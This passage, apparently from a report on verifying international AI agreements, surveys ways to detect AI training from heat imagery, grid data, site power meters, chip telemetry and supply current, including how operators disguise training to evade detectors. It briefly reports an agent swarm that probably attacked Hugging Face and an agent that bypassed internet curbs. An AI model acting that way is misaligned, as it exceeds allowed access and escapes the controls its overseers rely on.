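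How often a site can be imaged in detailed heat data has depended on very few satellites. According to ESA, the European Space Agency, SatVu's first satellite, HotSat-1, could resolve details as small as 3.5 metres by day and night, but it stopped working in December 2023. Its successor, HotSat-2, reached orbit on 30 March 2026 and has the same resolution. UP42, which resells the images, offers daily acquisition anywhere in the world on its page *SatVu*. The page also shows an image of a data centre in Abilene, Texas, the city where OpenAI has its Stargate campus. SatVu's *High resolution thermal data from space* describes a planned fleet of nine satellites that would pass over a site 10 to 20 times a day. An analyst can compare one night with the next using one image a day, but would need several a day to trace the daily cycle. Free images are much coarser. HAQAST (2025), a NASA team that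 works on health and air quality, has begun exploring heat data from the Landsat 8 satellite at a data centre in Atlanta, but Landsat 8 returns to each place only every 16 days.

An analyst would also have to allow for warm weather, sunlight on the roof and the type of cooling, all of which affect the surface temperatures a satellite sees. The Federation of American Scientists leaves heat images of data centres to future research. The closest thing to a success comes from another industry. ISS Tracker's *SatVu zooms in on energy facilities in Cuba, India and Australia* quotes SatVu's chief technology officer, who says the company imaged a Cuban refinery running before the public learned of its restart. He claims that such images also show how intensely a facility is operating. Detecting a refinery's restart after a shutdown is far easier than detecting a data centre's move from 237 to 291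 megawatts.

### Swings that training puts on the grid

Training may be easier to recognize from how quickly the power changes. In a large run the chips compute together and then wait together while they exchange gradients, so the power of the whole cluster rises and falls. Patel and colleagues recorded swings within two seconds of up to 37.5% of provisioned power in training clusters and up to 9% in inference clusters. On the 300-megawatt site these swings would be 112 and 27 megawatts. Unlike the level of power, this difference does not depend much on how many customers the service has.

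An observer needs readings at least every couple of seconds to see the swings, the interval Patel and colleagues used, so hourly meter data is too coarse. Grid operators have sensors fast enough to record the network's voltage and frequency, and Wang and colleagues and Vercellino and colleagues both describe synchronised training as a recognised concern for grid stability. However, Patel and colleagues used meters inside the building. Detecting the same pattern from a distance is harder, because other loads share the lines and the observer has to work out which site caused the disturbance.

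Grid companies can detect changes in data-centre demand if they are large enough. In July 2024, about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre load in Northern Virginia dropped off the grid within 82 seconds. A fault on a transmission line had led automatic switches to disconnect the data centres to protect their equipment. An observer who saw only the sudden fall in demand might have mistaken it for a mass shutdown of computing jobs.

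Power swings also show only that some synchronised job is running, and many such jobs are harmless. Vercellino and colleagues trained a small image generator on 16 servers, and the power draw swung between about 12 and 48 kilowatts as the software paused to test the model. The size of the swings could still help detect a dash, in which the operator suspends its experiments in favour of one big run. If ten equal jobs swing independently, their combined swing is typically about a third of that from a single job on all the chips, or 36 megawatts instead of 112. Merging them would therefore roughly triple the swing, even though the same chips were training before and after. These figures come from simple statistics, and real jobs differ in size and rhythm.

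Operators have good reason to smooth out large swings in power draw even if they have nothing to hide, because the swings strain transformers and can destabilise the grid. They already do so with software, hardware and batteries, and Patel and colleagues also suggest overlapping the computing and communication phases of a run. An observer who sees swings can infer that synchronised work is probably under way, but the absence of swings is only weak evidence against it, because a well-run training site may have none.

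### Slower service and withdrawn capacity

If an operator moves chips from serving customers to other work, outsiders might notice slower responses, tighter usage limits or less capacity for rent. These signs relate more directly to how the operator divides its chips than heat does, and outsiders can observe them without special equipment. Anyone with an account can time the responses every few minutes. Usage limits and rental offers change less often, and the company chooses when to change them.

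Growth in customers is also a common and innocent explanation for slower service. Wang and colleagues found that when the chips are full, additional requests wait longer without raising the power much. Vercellino and colleagues simulated an inference site that rejected requests once it could no longer answer within about ten seconds. It turned away about 3% of requests at 60% average occupancy and 15% at 80%. A popular product launch could therefore produce the slowdown that an observer expects from a dash. Slow service together with a fall in site power would be more suspicious, since overloaded servers normally run near their limit. However, an operator that used the freed chips for training would keep the power up.

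A real dash can also happen without these signs. An operator can free chips by suspending its experiments, which doesn't affect its customers. It can also serve customers with fewer chips by having each chip handle more requests at once. Wang and colleagues found that processing 256 requests at a time instead of 1 cut the energy per generated token by a factor of 17 to 72, depending on the setting. A service that already runs large batches has less to gain, and its users may notice slower answers, but the operator can choose how much to slow the service and for how many users.

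Rental capacity can disappear for reasons unrelated to training. When Anthropic took all of Colossus 1 in May 2026, others could no longer rent those chips, but Anthropic wanted them for inference. An analyst who read the lost capacity as a shift toward training would have had the direction backwards.

### OpenAI's pauses of 2026

Testing any of these signals requires a change of use whose date is public. OpenAI made several such changes in the summer of 2026. On 20 July it found that a swarm of its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, earlier that month. It then paused part of the reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the announcement on 18 August. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company's largest planned reinforcement learning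 run stayed on hold until 28 August. After another incident on 20 September, OpenAI announced a wider pause, which covered "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for the most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

It is unclear whether any heat image, grid record or service measurement showed these pauses before OpenAI disclosed them. The dates all come from OpenAI's statements.

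A rough calculation suggests that the signals would have been small. Assuming the paused work used 5% of OpenAI's chips, the share that final runs took in the earlier estimate, it would have accounted for 95 megawatts of the 1.9 gigawatts of capacity that OpenAI had at the end of 2025. If OpenAI used those chips to serve customers or for other research, and the old gap between 97% and 79% applied in full, total demand would have changed by about 17 megawatts, spread over however many sites were involved. If the chips had stood idle, demand would have fallen by roughly 80 megawatts, since the servers that Vercellino and colleagues measured drew about 12% of their rated power when idle. A fall of that size at one site should be visible in a utility's records, but a company short of computing power has little reason to leave chips idle for two weeks.

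Reinforcement learning is also hard to identify from the swings, because the chips spend much of their time generating attempts, which is inference. OpenAI resumed the large run on 28 August and began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, so renewed training and new customers would have raised demand within the same week, making their effects hard to separate.

The test is still possible in retrospect. A utility that supplies an OpenAI site could compare its hourly records for July to September with the announced dates, and an analyst could search SatVu's archive for night images of Abilene from before and after each pause. Either would also need OpenAI to disclose which sites it paused, when work there stopped and what the chips did instead. The 18 August announcement came after the first pause had begun, so an analyst relying on its date alone would look for the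 change at the wrong time.

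## Detecting training with a power meter at the data centre

A verifier can measure a site's power swings directly if an agreement lets it clamp a meter onto the incoming cable. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for recognising a large training run from such readings. In its scenario, the operator has declared that the site runs only inference, and the verifier owns the meter but trusts nothing else in the building.

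### Why training pulses

The power draw of a large training run swings because the chips repeatedly compute and then exchange gradients, and no chip can begin the next iteration until the exchange is finished. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), by a group from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, reports power readings from a large training job on H100s. The chips drew close to their maximum power while computing and could fall close to idle power while communicating.

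*EasyRider* (2026) reports that an H100's power falls by about 80% within milliseconds when it stops computing to communicate. It estimates that a job on 50,000 GPUs might swing between 35 and 7 megawatts. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) models training power to study its effect on the grid, and assumes a smaller average fall of 30%. In that model, the cycle of computing and communicating repeats 0.5 to 1.5 times a second, and the computing phase takes 55% to 80% of each cycle.

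Inference has no such common rhythm, because requests arrive irregularly and the serving software adds new ones and removes finished ones at every step. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, power fluctuated more during inference than during training at the frequencies that matter, but the fluctuation was spread over many frequencies, while in training it was concentrated in a narrow line at the frequency of the iterations.

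That line moves during a run. Every iteration waits for the slowest chip, so one overheating chip or congested network link slows the whole job, sometimes for hours. A test for a peak at one fixed frequency therefore works poorly. The better of two such tests detected 98% of simulated runs when the frequency was steady on average, but only 59% when it typically varied by 0.1 cycles per second and 23% when it varied by 0.4.

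### From power readings to a score

The detector has to follow a moving line through noise. Kimpson and colleagues use a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy, which face the same problem. The detector starts with five minutes of power readings, taken 20 times a second in the standard setting.

The verifier first makes a spectrogram, which shows how strongly the power fluctuates at each frequency over time. To make it, the verifier subtracts the average power and cuts the recording into 36 frames of 16 seconds, with a new frame starting every 8 seconds. A Fourier transform then gives the strength of the fluctuation at each frequency within each frame. Frames of this length can separate frequencies 1/16 of a cycle per second apart, so there are 23 frequency bins between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. Longer frames would separate frequencies more finely but leave fewer points for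 tracing a frequency that changes over time.

Next comes normalisation. For frequency bin k in frame j, the verifier computes

L(k, j) = ln( S(k, j) / median of S in frame j )

where S is the strength of the fluctuation. A bin at the median gets 0, and a bin 20 times stronger gets about 3. Because each frame has its own median, a general rise in the site's power does not look like a line.

The verifier then searches for the path through the spectrogram, with one bin per frame, that has the highest score. The score is

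V = (1/n) × max over all paths of [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − λ × Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

where n is the number of frames and kⱼ is the bin that the path occupies in frame j. The first sum rewards a path for staying on bright bins. The second charges it for changing frequency, at a price λ of 1 for every bin it moves. If a line 20 times brighter than the median shifts by one bin, a path that follows it pays 1 and collects 3. Random noise also has bright bins, but they are scattered, so a path pays heavily to move from one to the next.

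With 23 bins and 36 frames, there are about 10⁴⁹ possible paths. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best one without trying them all. It moves through the recording frame by frame and keeps only the best path ending in each bin.

Even a recording of pure noise has a best path, so the verifier needs a threshold score. Kimpson and colleagues simulated many recordings of an innocent site and chose the score that only 1% of them exceeded, about 0.91. One of their inference recordings scored 0.73. A path that never changes frequency reaches 0.91 if its bins are typically about 2.5 times as strong as the median. Eight small training and fine-tuning jobs shared a tenth of the innocent site's computing power, so the threshold already allows for their faint lines.

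### The meter it needs

The detector works with a modest meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second.

The first condition depends on how fast training's power draw pulses. To follow a rhythm correctly, a meter must take more than two readings per cycle, or more than three a second for the fastest runs in the model. Two readings a second are still enough for detection, because a rhythm too fast for the meter appears in the readings as a slower one, as a wheel on film can seem to turn slowly, and the detector finds that slower rhythm. Some meters filter out fast fluctuations to avoid this effect, and they would need about 3.4 readings a second. At one reading a second, detection falls to 33%, and at one every two seconds it is no better than chance.

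Each meter reading is also an average of the power over a short window. If the window lasts one second and the run pulses once a second, every window contains exactly one full pulse and all the readings are the same. The detection rate was 94% with a half-second window and 32% with a one-second window.

Operators' existing equipment may be too slow. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a large training site whose monitoring system reads critical equipment at most once every three seconds. Patel and colleagues' two-second records could show the size of the swings, but this detector could not have used them. Utilities often have one-second readings, and Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) designed a detector for those in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* and tested it on a simulated grid. The detector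 for utility readings looks for several substations whose loads rise and fall together, so it can only find a job that spans several sites.

### How many runs it catches

Kimpson and colleagues simulated 200 recordings with a large training run and 200 without for each setting. When the operator did not try to hide the run, the detector caught every run if the rhythm wandered by up to 0.4 cycles per second. It caught 99% at 0.8 and 96% at 1.5, which equals the fastest rhythm in the model. An idealised test, given the exact statistics of both kinds of site, caught every run, so the detector comes within four percentage points of what is possible.

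With a 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute window, an innocent site would set off about three alarms a day, since a day has 288 windows. The verifier can avoid this by combining the windows. It ranks each window's score against 5,000 scores from innocent recordings to get p, roughly the share of innocent windows that score at least as high. It then turns p into a multiplier, 1/(2√p), and raises an alarm when the product of all the multipliers passes 1,000.

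A window in the top 1% multiplies the evidence by about five, while one at the median multiplies it by 0.7, so an innocent site's total tends to shrink. A window whose score exceeds all 5,000 innocent scores multiplies it by about 35. Two of those in a row are enough to raise an alarm, so the shortest possible detection delay is ten minutes. Kimpson and colleagues set the rule to give a false alarm at no more than 0.1% of innocent sites, however long the verifier watches. In 2,000 simulated innocent days it gave three false alarms, or 0.15%, which is consistent with the target given the small number of alarms.

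They also simulated operators who know how the detector works and try to hide from it. The detector still caught at least 95% of five-minute windows in 43 of the 46 forms and degrees of concealment in their main comparison. The table shows the two hardest cases, each labelled with the extra compute the operator needed to train an equally good model.

| | Concealment costing 267% more compute | Concealment costing 93% more compute |
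|---|---|---|
| Five-minute windows missed | 55% | 73% |
| Runs caught within an hour | 68% | 44% |
| Runs caught within six hours | 100% | 75% |
| Runs caught within a day | 100% | 87% |

The cheaper concealment method is also harder to detect, so a rational operator would choose it. Monitoring for longer would hardly help the verifier detect it. In 25 of the 200 runs, the evidence did not grow on average, so the test would probably never have flagged them. Adding up the evidence from all possible paths, instead of using only the best one, would help somewhat. When Kimpson and colleagues did this, the share of windows caught rose from 28% to 36% for the cheaper method and from 45% to 61% for the other.

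Concealing a training run makes it take longer, even if nobody detects it. If concealment requires 93% more compute, the 84-day run on 200,000 H100s would take about 162 days, and the 18-day run at the gigawatt site about 35. That would give other kinds of monitoring more time to notice something. But the estimates of extra compute come from training a model of only 30 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than a frontier model, on a single chip. When Kimpson and colleagues tuned the training settings separately for concealed and unconcealed runs, the less demanding method of concealment still required 81% more compute. For the other method, they had predicted 163% more compute from a standard theory but measured 267%, so the theory is not a reliable way to extend these estimates to a much larger model.

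### Where the detector could fail

All of these detection rates come from simulated power readings. The simulated training follows Ko and Zhu's model, which is based on published measurements of chips and data centres, but they had no access to measurements from the newest AI sites. The simulated inference has weaker support, because Kimpson and colleagues designed it and have not compared it with real recordings. They made it noisy so that it would be hard to distinguish from training. However, if real inference has a more regular rhythm than their model, the threshold is too low and there will be more false alarms. A verifier could instead set the threshold using the site's own records from a period when it knows no training took place.

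Real training may also look different from the model. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) identifies brief dips, short bursts and long square pulses as typical shapes. Chaudhary and colleagues describe a spike in power during the exchange between chips, while the other sources describe a dip. The detector should respond to either, since it detects only repetition.

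A bigger concern is that the detector could miss some ordinary runs because their pulse is too slow. An iteration can last from one to ten seconds, according to *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026), but the detector stops searching at 0.3 cycles per second, or one cycle every 3.3 seconds. The verifier can search for slower rhythms, but it would need longer frames.

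#### Loads that resemble training

Other workloads can draw power in the same rhythm as training. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five that do no training, including a periodic stream of inference requests, an ordinary scientific program with a regular cycle, and a program that performs every step of training and then discards the result. They gave the verifier three more elaborate classifiers, and each labelled all five workloads as training in at least 97% of recordings. Better classifiers or faster meters would not solve this, because a detector that measures only power cannot distinguish two programs that draw it in the same pattern.

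An alarm therefore shows that something at the site is running on a training-like schedule. The verifier still has to find out what it is, perhaps with sensors on individual chips.

The hardware can also produce a rhythm, as on one A100 chip, where the power-management system created a fluctuation at 0.31 to 0.45 cycles per second, inside the range the detector searches. This matters less at a large site because the controllers on different chips are not synchronised. Their combined fluctuation should grow only with the square root of the number of chips, while a training pulse grows in proportion to that number. With 10,000 chips, the controllers' fluctuation would be a hundredth as large relative to the training pulse as it is on one chip. Gravitational-wave researchers keep lists of known interference from their own instruments, and a verifier could do the same for each site if it had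 enough access to study the hardware.

#### Smoothing and energy storage

Batteries or other energy stores between the chips and the meter could flatten the load entirely, which Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate. This may be the most serious limit on detection, because operators already smooth their power to protect the grid. *EasyRider* proposes a power supply for each rack that turns the 80% drop into a gradual change lasting tens of seconds. The 100-megawatt study found that smoothing software removed the training pulses completely on a region-scale cluster while affecting performance by less than 3%. The smaller concealment penalty in the table is 93%, so the claim that hiding training carries a large penalty holds only where the site has no effective smoothing.

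If an energy store hides the training pulse, the verifier can put the meter between the store and the chips, where the pulse is still visible, or meter the store itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the store sits inside the racks, the meter has to move closer to the chips. Software smoothing is harder to get around because it evens out the power that the chips themselves draw. A faint periodic signal might survive that is too small to see on a graph but strong enough for the detector, though nobody appears to have tested this on a smoothed recording.

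#### Training without a common rhythm

The detector looks for chips that work in step, but some training does not need them to. Choukse and colleagues note that asynchronous methods, in which chips update the model without waiting for one another, avoid the power swings but can reduce accuracy or slow learning. Kimpson and colleagues excluded such runs from their main tests. When they simulated one run with a very irregular rhythm, two of their classifiers detected it in 47% and 59% of recordings, and the third detected it in all of them.

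### How much computation a power reading can rule out

An agreement may allow some training but limit its size. The detector cannot measure the size of a run, so the verifier needs another way to estimate the number of operations. Energy use is an obvious candidate because every operation consumes energy. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines how much undeclared computation a site could do before its energy use revealed it.

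The energy that a meter records over a period is

E = r × C + E₀

where C is the number of operations, r is the energy per operation and E₀ is the overhead, such as cooling and the power that chips draw when idle. If the verifier knew r and E₀ exactly, it could calculate C. But r depends on what the chip is doing. On an A100, Kimpson and colleagues measured values from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. The number format made the largest difference, a factor of 13.5 between the most and least expensive. The values being multiplied mattered by a factor of 1.9, and their location in memory by only 4%. The chip's voltage probably adds another factor of about 1.5, an estimate from physics that they could not test.

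Suppose the operator declares its work honestly and the verifier confirms the number format. With 16-bit numbers, r still ranges from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. The verifier cannot object to any energy total that the declared work could have produced at the high end of that range. If the work really ran at the low end, the difference is energy that could have paid for something else. The largest amount of hidden work that the meter cannot exclude is therefore

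hidden operations ≤ [ (r_high − r_low) × D + ΔE₀ ] / r_hidden

where D is the number of declared operations, ΔE₀ is the uncertainty in the overhead and r_hidden is the lowest energy cost of a hidden operation. A second limit applies as well, because the hidden work has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

For an A100 whose declared work uses 42% of its capacity of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the uncertainty in r amounts to about 143 watts and the uncertainty in overhead to 41, for a total of 184. At 0.51 picojoules per operation, the lowest energy that Kimpson and colleagues allow for, 184 watts could power 3.6 × 10¹⁴ hidden operations per second, or 1.16 times the chip's capacity. The result can exceed 1 because the bound allows hidden work to use 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast as the declared 16-bit ones. The verifier's worst case is 42%,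 because less declared work would leave less energy in doubt and more would leave less time for hidden work.

The figure of 1.16 is an upper bound because it assumes that every unknown favours the operator at once. To find how much undeclared work could actually be hidden, Kimpson and colleagues compared pairs of runs that used the same total energy, one of which included extra undeclared work. The extra work reached 0.41 of the chip's capacity, so the true worst case for a power meter when the number format is known lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

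Earlier examples assumed that training runs at 35% of a chip's peak speed. A bound above 0.35 cannot rule out a hidden run at that speed, and even the demonstrated 0.41 exceeds that. But the demonstration ran simple 8-bit calculations, which Kimpson and colleagues do not consider a workable way to train a frontier model from scratch. If the hidden work must use 16-bit numbers, the upper bound falls from 1.16 to 0.66, which is still too high to be useful.

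The bound becomes tighter as the verifier learns more. The table gives the results and the shortest time in which 200,000 H100s could complete a hidden run of Grok 4's size, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The durations are only illustrative, because they extrapolate from measurements of single A100s to a large cluster of newer chips. Each row includes the assumptions of the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows | Hidden work it cannot exclude, as a share of capacity | Shortest hidden run (days) |
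|---|---|---|
| Number format of the declared work | 1.16 | 25 |
| Energy cost of the declared work, from running it again | 0.34 | 86 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much energy as a measured language-model calculation | 0.071 | 412 |
| Chips stay warm and in use throughout | 0.059 | 496 |

The first two rows impose no real constraint, since an open run on the same cluster would take 84 days. For the rows below, the verifier could say that a hidden run of this size would take more than a year. That guarantee would be valuable but depends on assumptions that a verifier cannot yet check.

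Re-running the declared work helps only if the verifier knows the clock speed at which the operator ran it, because the clock speed is tied to the voltage. Otherwise, the bound stays at about 1. There is currently no reliable way to read the clock speed from outside, although Kimpson and colleagues suggest that an antenna beside the rack might do it. They also assume that repeating the work on other hardware uses nearly the same energy per operation. The four A100s they tested were within 2% to 3% of each other, but they did not test different chip models.

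The fall from 0.34 to 0.071 relies on measurements of one part of a small language model. Kimpson and colleagues tested two versions of that part and found that its operations used about five times as much energy as the least energy-intensive ones the chip can perform. They do not claim that all useful work uses this much energy per operation, and a hidden program that used less would make the bound too low.

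The measurements also come from the chips' own energy counters, which a verifier would not trust. A separate meter on the power cable would add its own error and would also record cooling and conversion losses, making the overhead more uncertain. The formula covers only one chip. At a real site, the operator decides how to spread the declared work over thousands of chips, and Kimpson and colleagues leave open how to calculate a bound for that case.

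## Identifying workloads at the individual chip

A meter on a site's incoming cable cannot show which chips are responsible for a training-like rhythm or whether they are really training. A verifier that examines a single chip gets a much cleaner signal, because it sees one load instead of the sum of thousands. The verifier can collect the chip's self-reported readings or clamp its own sensor onto the chip's power cable.

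### Two ways to read a chip

Software on a host computer can read measurements from an Nvidia chip through an interface called NVML. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine of these measurements: how busy the computing units and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the traffic in each direction between the chip and the host. The software can collect all nine once a second without noticeably slowing the chip, and none of them reveals the model's parameters or its data.

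The outside sensor is a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around the power cable and detects changes in the current's magnetic field. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used one to record the current of a single chip about ten million times a second. Because the coil responds only to changes, it cannot measure the steady level of the current or the total energy used.

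| | The chip's own telemetry | External current probe |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Nine readings, including power, memory in use and temperature | One reading, the changes in supply current |
| Readings per second | 1 | Up to about 10 million |
| Access needed | Software on the host computer | Physical access to the server, and probably continuous monitoring on site |
| Whom the verifier must trust | Whoever controls the host and the chip's firmware | Whoever guards the probe |

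Chip-reported power has gaps even when nobody interferes with it. Yang and Adámek (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested the built-in sensor on more than 70 Nvidia GPUs and found that on the A100 and H100 it samples only 25% of the running time. During the other 75%, the chip's power could change drastically without affecting the reported figure. Rahman and Tajdari compared reported power with smart-plug readings on a desktop computer with a consumer GPU. For ordinary work, each extra watt the GPU reported corresponded to 0.97 watts at the plug, but this result may not hold for data-centre chips.

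One reading per second is also too slow to capture the rhythm of most training runs, as it was for the site-level detector. A telemetry classifier has to rely on other signals instead, such as how memory use grows at the start of a job.

### Classifying work from telemetry

Researchers built classifiers of this kind before anyone proposed them for arms control. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, published 3,430 labelled jobs from a university computing cluster, with seven GPU readings for each. Their best classifier identified which of 26 types of neural network a job was running with 93% accuracy from a 60-second sample. Accuracy was lower when the sample came from a job's first minute, probably because loading data looks much the same for every network. All the labelled jobs were training jobs, so the test did not measure whether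 the method can distinguish training from inference. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, writes that classifiers built on data such as this identify AI training with 95% accuracy, but Tang and colleagues reported a different score on a different task.

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs, about 117 GPU-hours, on nine Nvidia GPU models ranging from a laptop chip to the B200. Training accounted for 867 runs, including 421 they had disguised as something else, and inference for 352. The remaining 185 covered either other work, such as scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining and video processing, or an idle chip.

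The classifier cuts the readings into 30-second windows and computes 166 numbers for each, such as average power, how much the power varies, and whether its pattern repeats. A random forest of 400 decision trees then labels each window, with each tree voting on whether the window contains training. The numbers that describe change over time are essential. When Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 inference jobs with different settings on an H100, 35% had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic within the range of training. A rule based on that ratio alone would have flagged those jobs as training.

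The classifier labelled 98.2% of windows correctly. It identified 98.9% of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others as training. Accuracy barely fell with five-second windows, so detection on a single chip can take only seconds. The classifier also worked on unfamiliar hardware. When Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, it labelled at least 99.4% of undisguised work correctly. But classifiers trained only on a single consumer GPU often labelled fewer than half of the data-centre windows correctly.

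At its false-alarm rate of 3.06%, the classifier would wrongly flag about 88 of the 2,880 half-minute windows that a chip that never trains produces each day. If 1% of the windows at a site contained training, only about a quarter of the flagged windows would contain it. Training dominated the test corpus, so the classifier's 97% precision there does not carry over to a site where training is rare. A verifier could require several flagged windows before raising an alarm, which would help if the errors were random but not if the classifier consistently mistook one permitted workload for training.

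#### Disguised training

Rahman and Tajdari developed 20 families of disguise for training workloads in five rounds and retrained the classifier after each round. A classifier that had seen only ordinary work caught from none to all of the disguised training, depending on the disguise. After retraining, it caught every disguise it had learned from. For a fairer test, they left out each family in turn and tested the classifier on the disguises it had not seen. Average accuracy was then 92.2%, and detection fell below 90% for five of the 20 families.

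Detection rates were lowest when the evader knew the classifier's inner workings. The classifier caught 87% of one family of these evasive workloads and only 43% of the other. The second family used a light form of fine-tuning that changes only a small fraction of a model's parameters, so its low detection rate matters more for quick improvements to an existing model than for a full-scale training run.

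Rahman and Tajdari describe an evader with this knowledge as "a disaster scenario for governance", comparable to someone stealing the classifier from the regulator. *whitebox evasion is the baseline for gpu workload*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats it as the normal case, because states that distrust each other will accept only a detector that both can inspect, so the operator will know how it works from the day the agreement is signed. The post recommends publishing the method but keeping the schedule of measurements random and secret. This view seems right for an agreement between rivals, and it makes the 43% and 87% figures better guides to performance than the headline 98%. The higher figures are more relevant to a cloud provider watching its customers, because it can keep its classifier private.

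Disguised runs spread over several GPUs were much easier to detect. The classifier caught at least 99.6% of them, even with disguises that were not in its training data. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this to distinctive traffic between the chips. That explanation is uncertain because the nine readings cover traffic between each chip and its host but not the direct links between chips.

They also argue that physical differences between training and inference help a verifier tell them apart. The backward step of training takes about twice as much computation as the forward step, so processing the same text takes about three times as much energy in training as in inference. But a verifier that reads only telemetry does not know how much text the chip has processed. The fine-tuning and inference measurements by Wang and colleagues showed that a chip running at its power limit can look much the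 same during training and inference.

### Classifying work from supply current

Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 930 five-second traces on a single Nvidia H200. They ran 17 openly available language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each in inference and in three kinds of training, along with 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier is also a random forest, but it uses 30 numbers that mostly describe how fluctuations in current are distributed across frequencies, and none of them depends on the absolute size of the signal. It works in two stages, first separating AI work from other work and then training from inference.

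The classifier assigned 97% of the traces to the right one of three classes (training, inference or non-AI work), even though its training data included no traces from the models being tested. Labelling every trace "training" would have scored 55%. The very high sampling rate was largely unnecessary. Almost all of the useful signal lay below 20,000 cycles per second, and accuracy was still about 95% with only one reading in 256. A verifier could therefore use cheaper equipment.

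Training is recognizable mainly by the parameter update at the end of each step. The forward and backward passes before it involve heavy arithmetic. The update needs little arithmetic per parameter, but the chip has to read and rewrite a great many numbers, so memory speed probably limits how fast the update runs. While the computing units wait for data, the chip's current drops briefly and fluctuates more slowly. Inference has no update, so its current does not show this dip.

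Gargiulo and Kulp turned this into a second test for traces that the forest labels as inference. It measures

depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average of the current's strength) / (median strength)

The depth is near 0 for a steady load and about 0.67 for a pause in which the current falls to a third of its usual strength. The test also requires the fluctuation during the dip to be mostly low-frequency, because an idle chip produces a dip too, but with mostly high-frequency noise. The test can therefore detect an update too brief to shift the numbers that the forest computes over the whole five seconds.

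They then made 680 more recordings of training, disguised in four ways. When the classifier learned from three disguises and was tested on the fourth, it detected at least 99% of the training for three of the four. For the hardest disguise, it detected between 48% and 88%, and the dip test raised this to at least 98%. They set the dip test's threosold so that it would flag none of their innocent recordings, so the lack of false alarms on those recordings is no evidence about new ones.

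Disguising the training also cut throughput by 28% to 69% compared with openly fine-tuning the same model. If those losses applied at larger scale, the 84-day run on 200,000 H100s would take 117 to 274 days, and the 18-day run at the gigawatt site would take 25 to 59. The lower end is the safer guide, because among the four models Gargiulo and Kulp tested, the largest had the smallest loss under three of the four disguises. That model had only 21 billion parameters and a different design from the others, so it is unclear whether the loss would keep shrinking at frontier scale. According to the LessWrong post, a loss of this size may not deter an evader whose motives are not economic.

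The two classifiers were tested against different disguises on different hardware, so their scores do not show which sensor is better. Gargiulo and Kulp think the faster probe makes disguise substantially more difficult, which is plausible because an update can finish long before the next telemetry reading.

### Checking the current against a declaration

Both classifiers depend on examples of forbidden work, and both did worse on disguises missing from those examples. In November 2026, Kimpson tested an alternative in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. The operator declares what the chip runs, the verifier records the chip's current during that work, and any later current that looks different raises an alarm. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* had already proposed the idea, but Kimpson found no earlier test of it with an external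 sensor.

He recorded 23.4 hours in total, using an H200 and a current probe. The declared work consisted of reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. He fitted an isolation forest only to recordings of that work. This method splits the data at random and gives unusual windows higher scores because they take fewer splits to separate from the rest. He set the threshold at the score that 5% of windows exceeded in separate recordings of declared work. The monitor raises an alarm when at least three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

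When it had complete recordings of the declared work, the check flagged at least 99.9% of windows containing training, disguised or not, without having seen any examples of training beforehand. Kimpson also hid 188 episodes of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, in a day of declared inference. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

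Some of these results are weaker than they appear. The analysis counted 47 of the 188 episodes as detections even though an alarm was already active when they began. Only about half an hour of the 8.8 hours was spent generating text, and the rest was idle. The monitor gave no false alarms in that half hour, but the test was too short to statistically rule out a rate as high as 6.3 an hour, or about 150 a day for each chip.

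#### What an alarm means

A classifier categorizes work, so its alarm means that the chip appears to be training. An alarm from the declaration check means only that the chip is doing something the operator did not declare. When Kimpson ran undeclared scientific-style programs, the declaration check was in alarm 99.8% of the time, while a classifier fitted to the same chip correctly raised no alarm because the programs were not training.

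This makes the declaration check harder to evade in principle, because hidden work has to resemble one particular permitted workload, whereas to get past a classifier it only has to look unlike training. However, the verifier learns less from each alarm. Scores for training and for undeclared non-AI work fell in the same narrow range, so a higher score did not make training more likely. Kimpson compares an alarm with an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry and may have an innocent explanation, such as a mistake in the declaration.

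The method also works only where an agreement obliges the operator to declare everything. A state monitoring a rival has no declaration to compare with, and cloud customers do not normally tell their provider what they will run.

#### When the recordings are wrong

The check depends on accurate and complete recordings, and Kimpson found that faulty ones cause two different kinds of failure. One occurs when the verifier has no recordings of a declared workload, so the monitor raises an alarm whenever the chip runs it. With recordings of text generation only, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's declared idle time. This makes the monitor useless, but the verifier can see that something is wrong.

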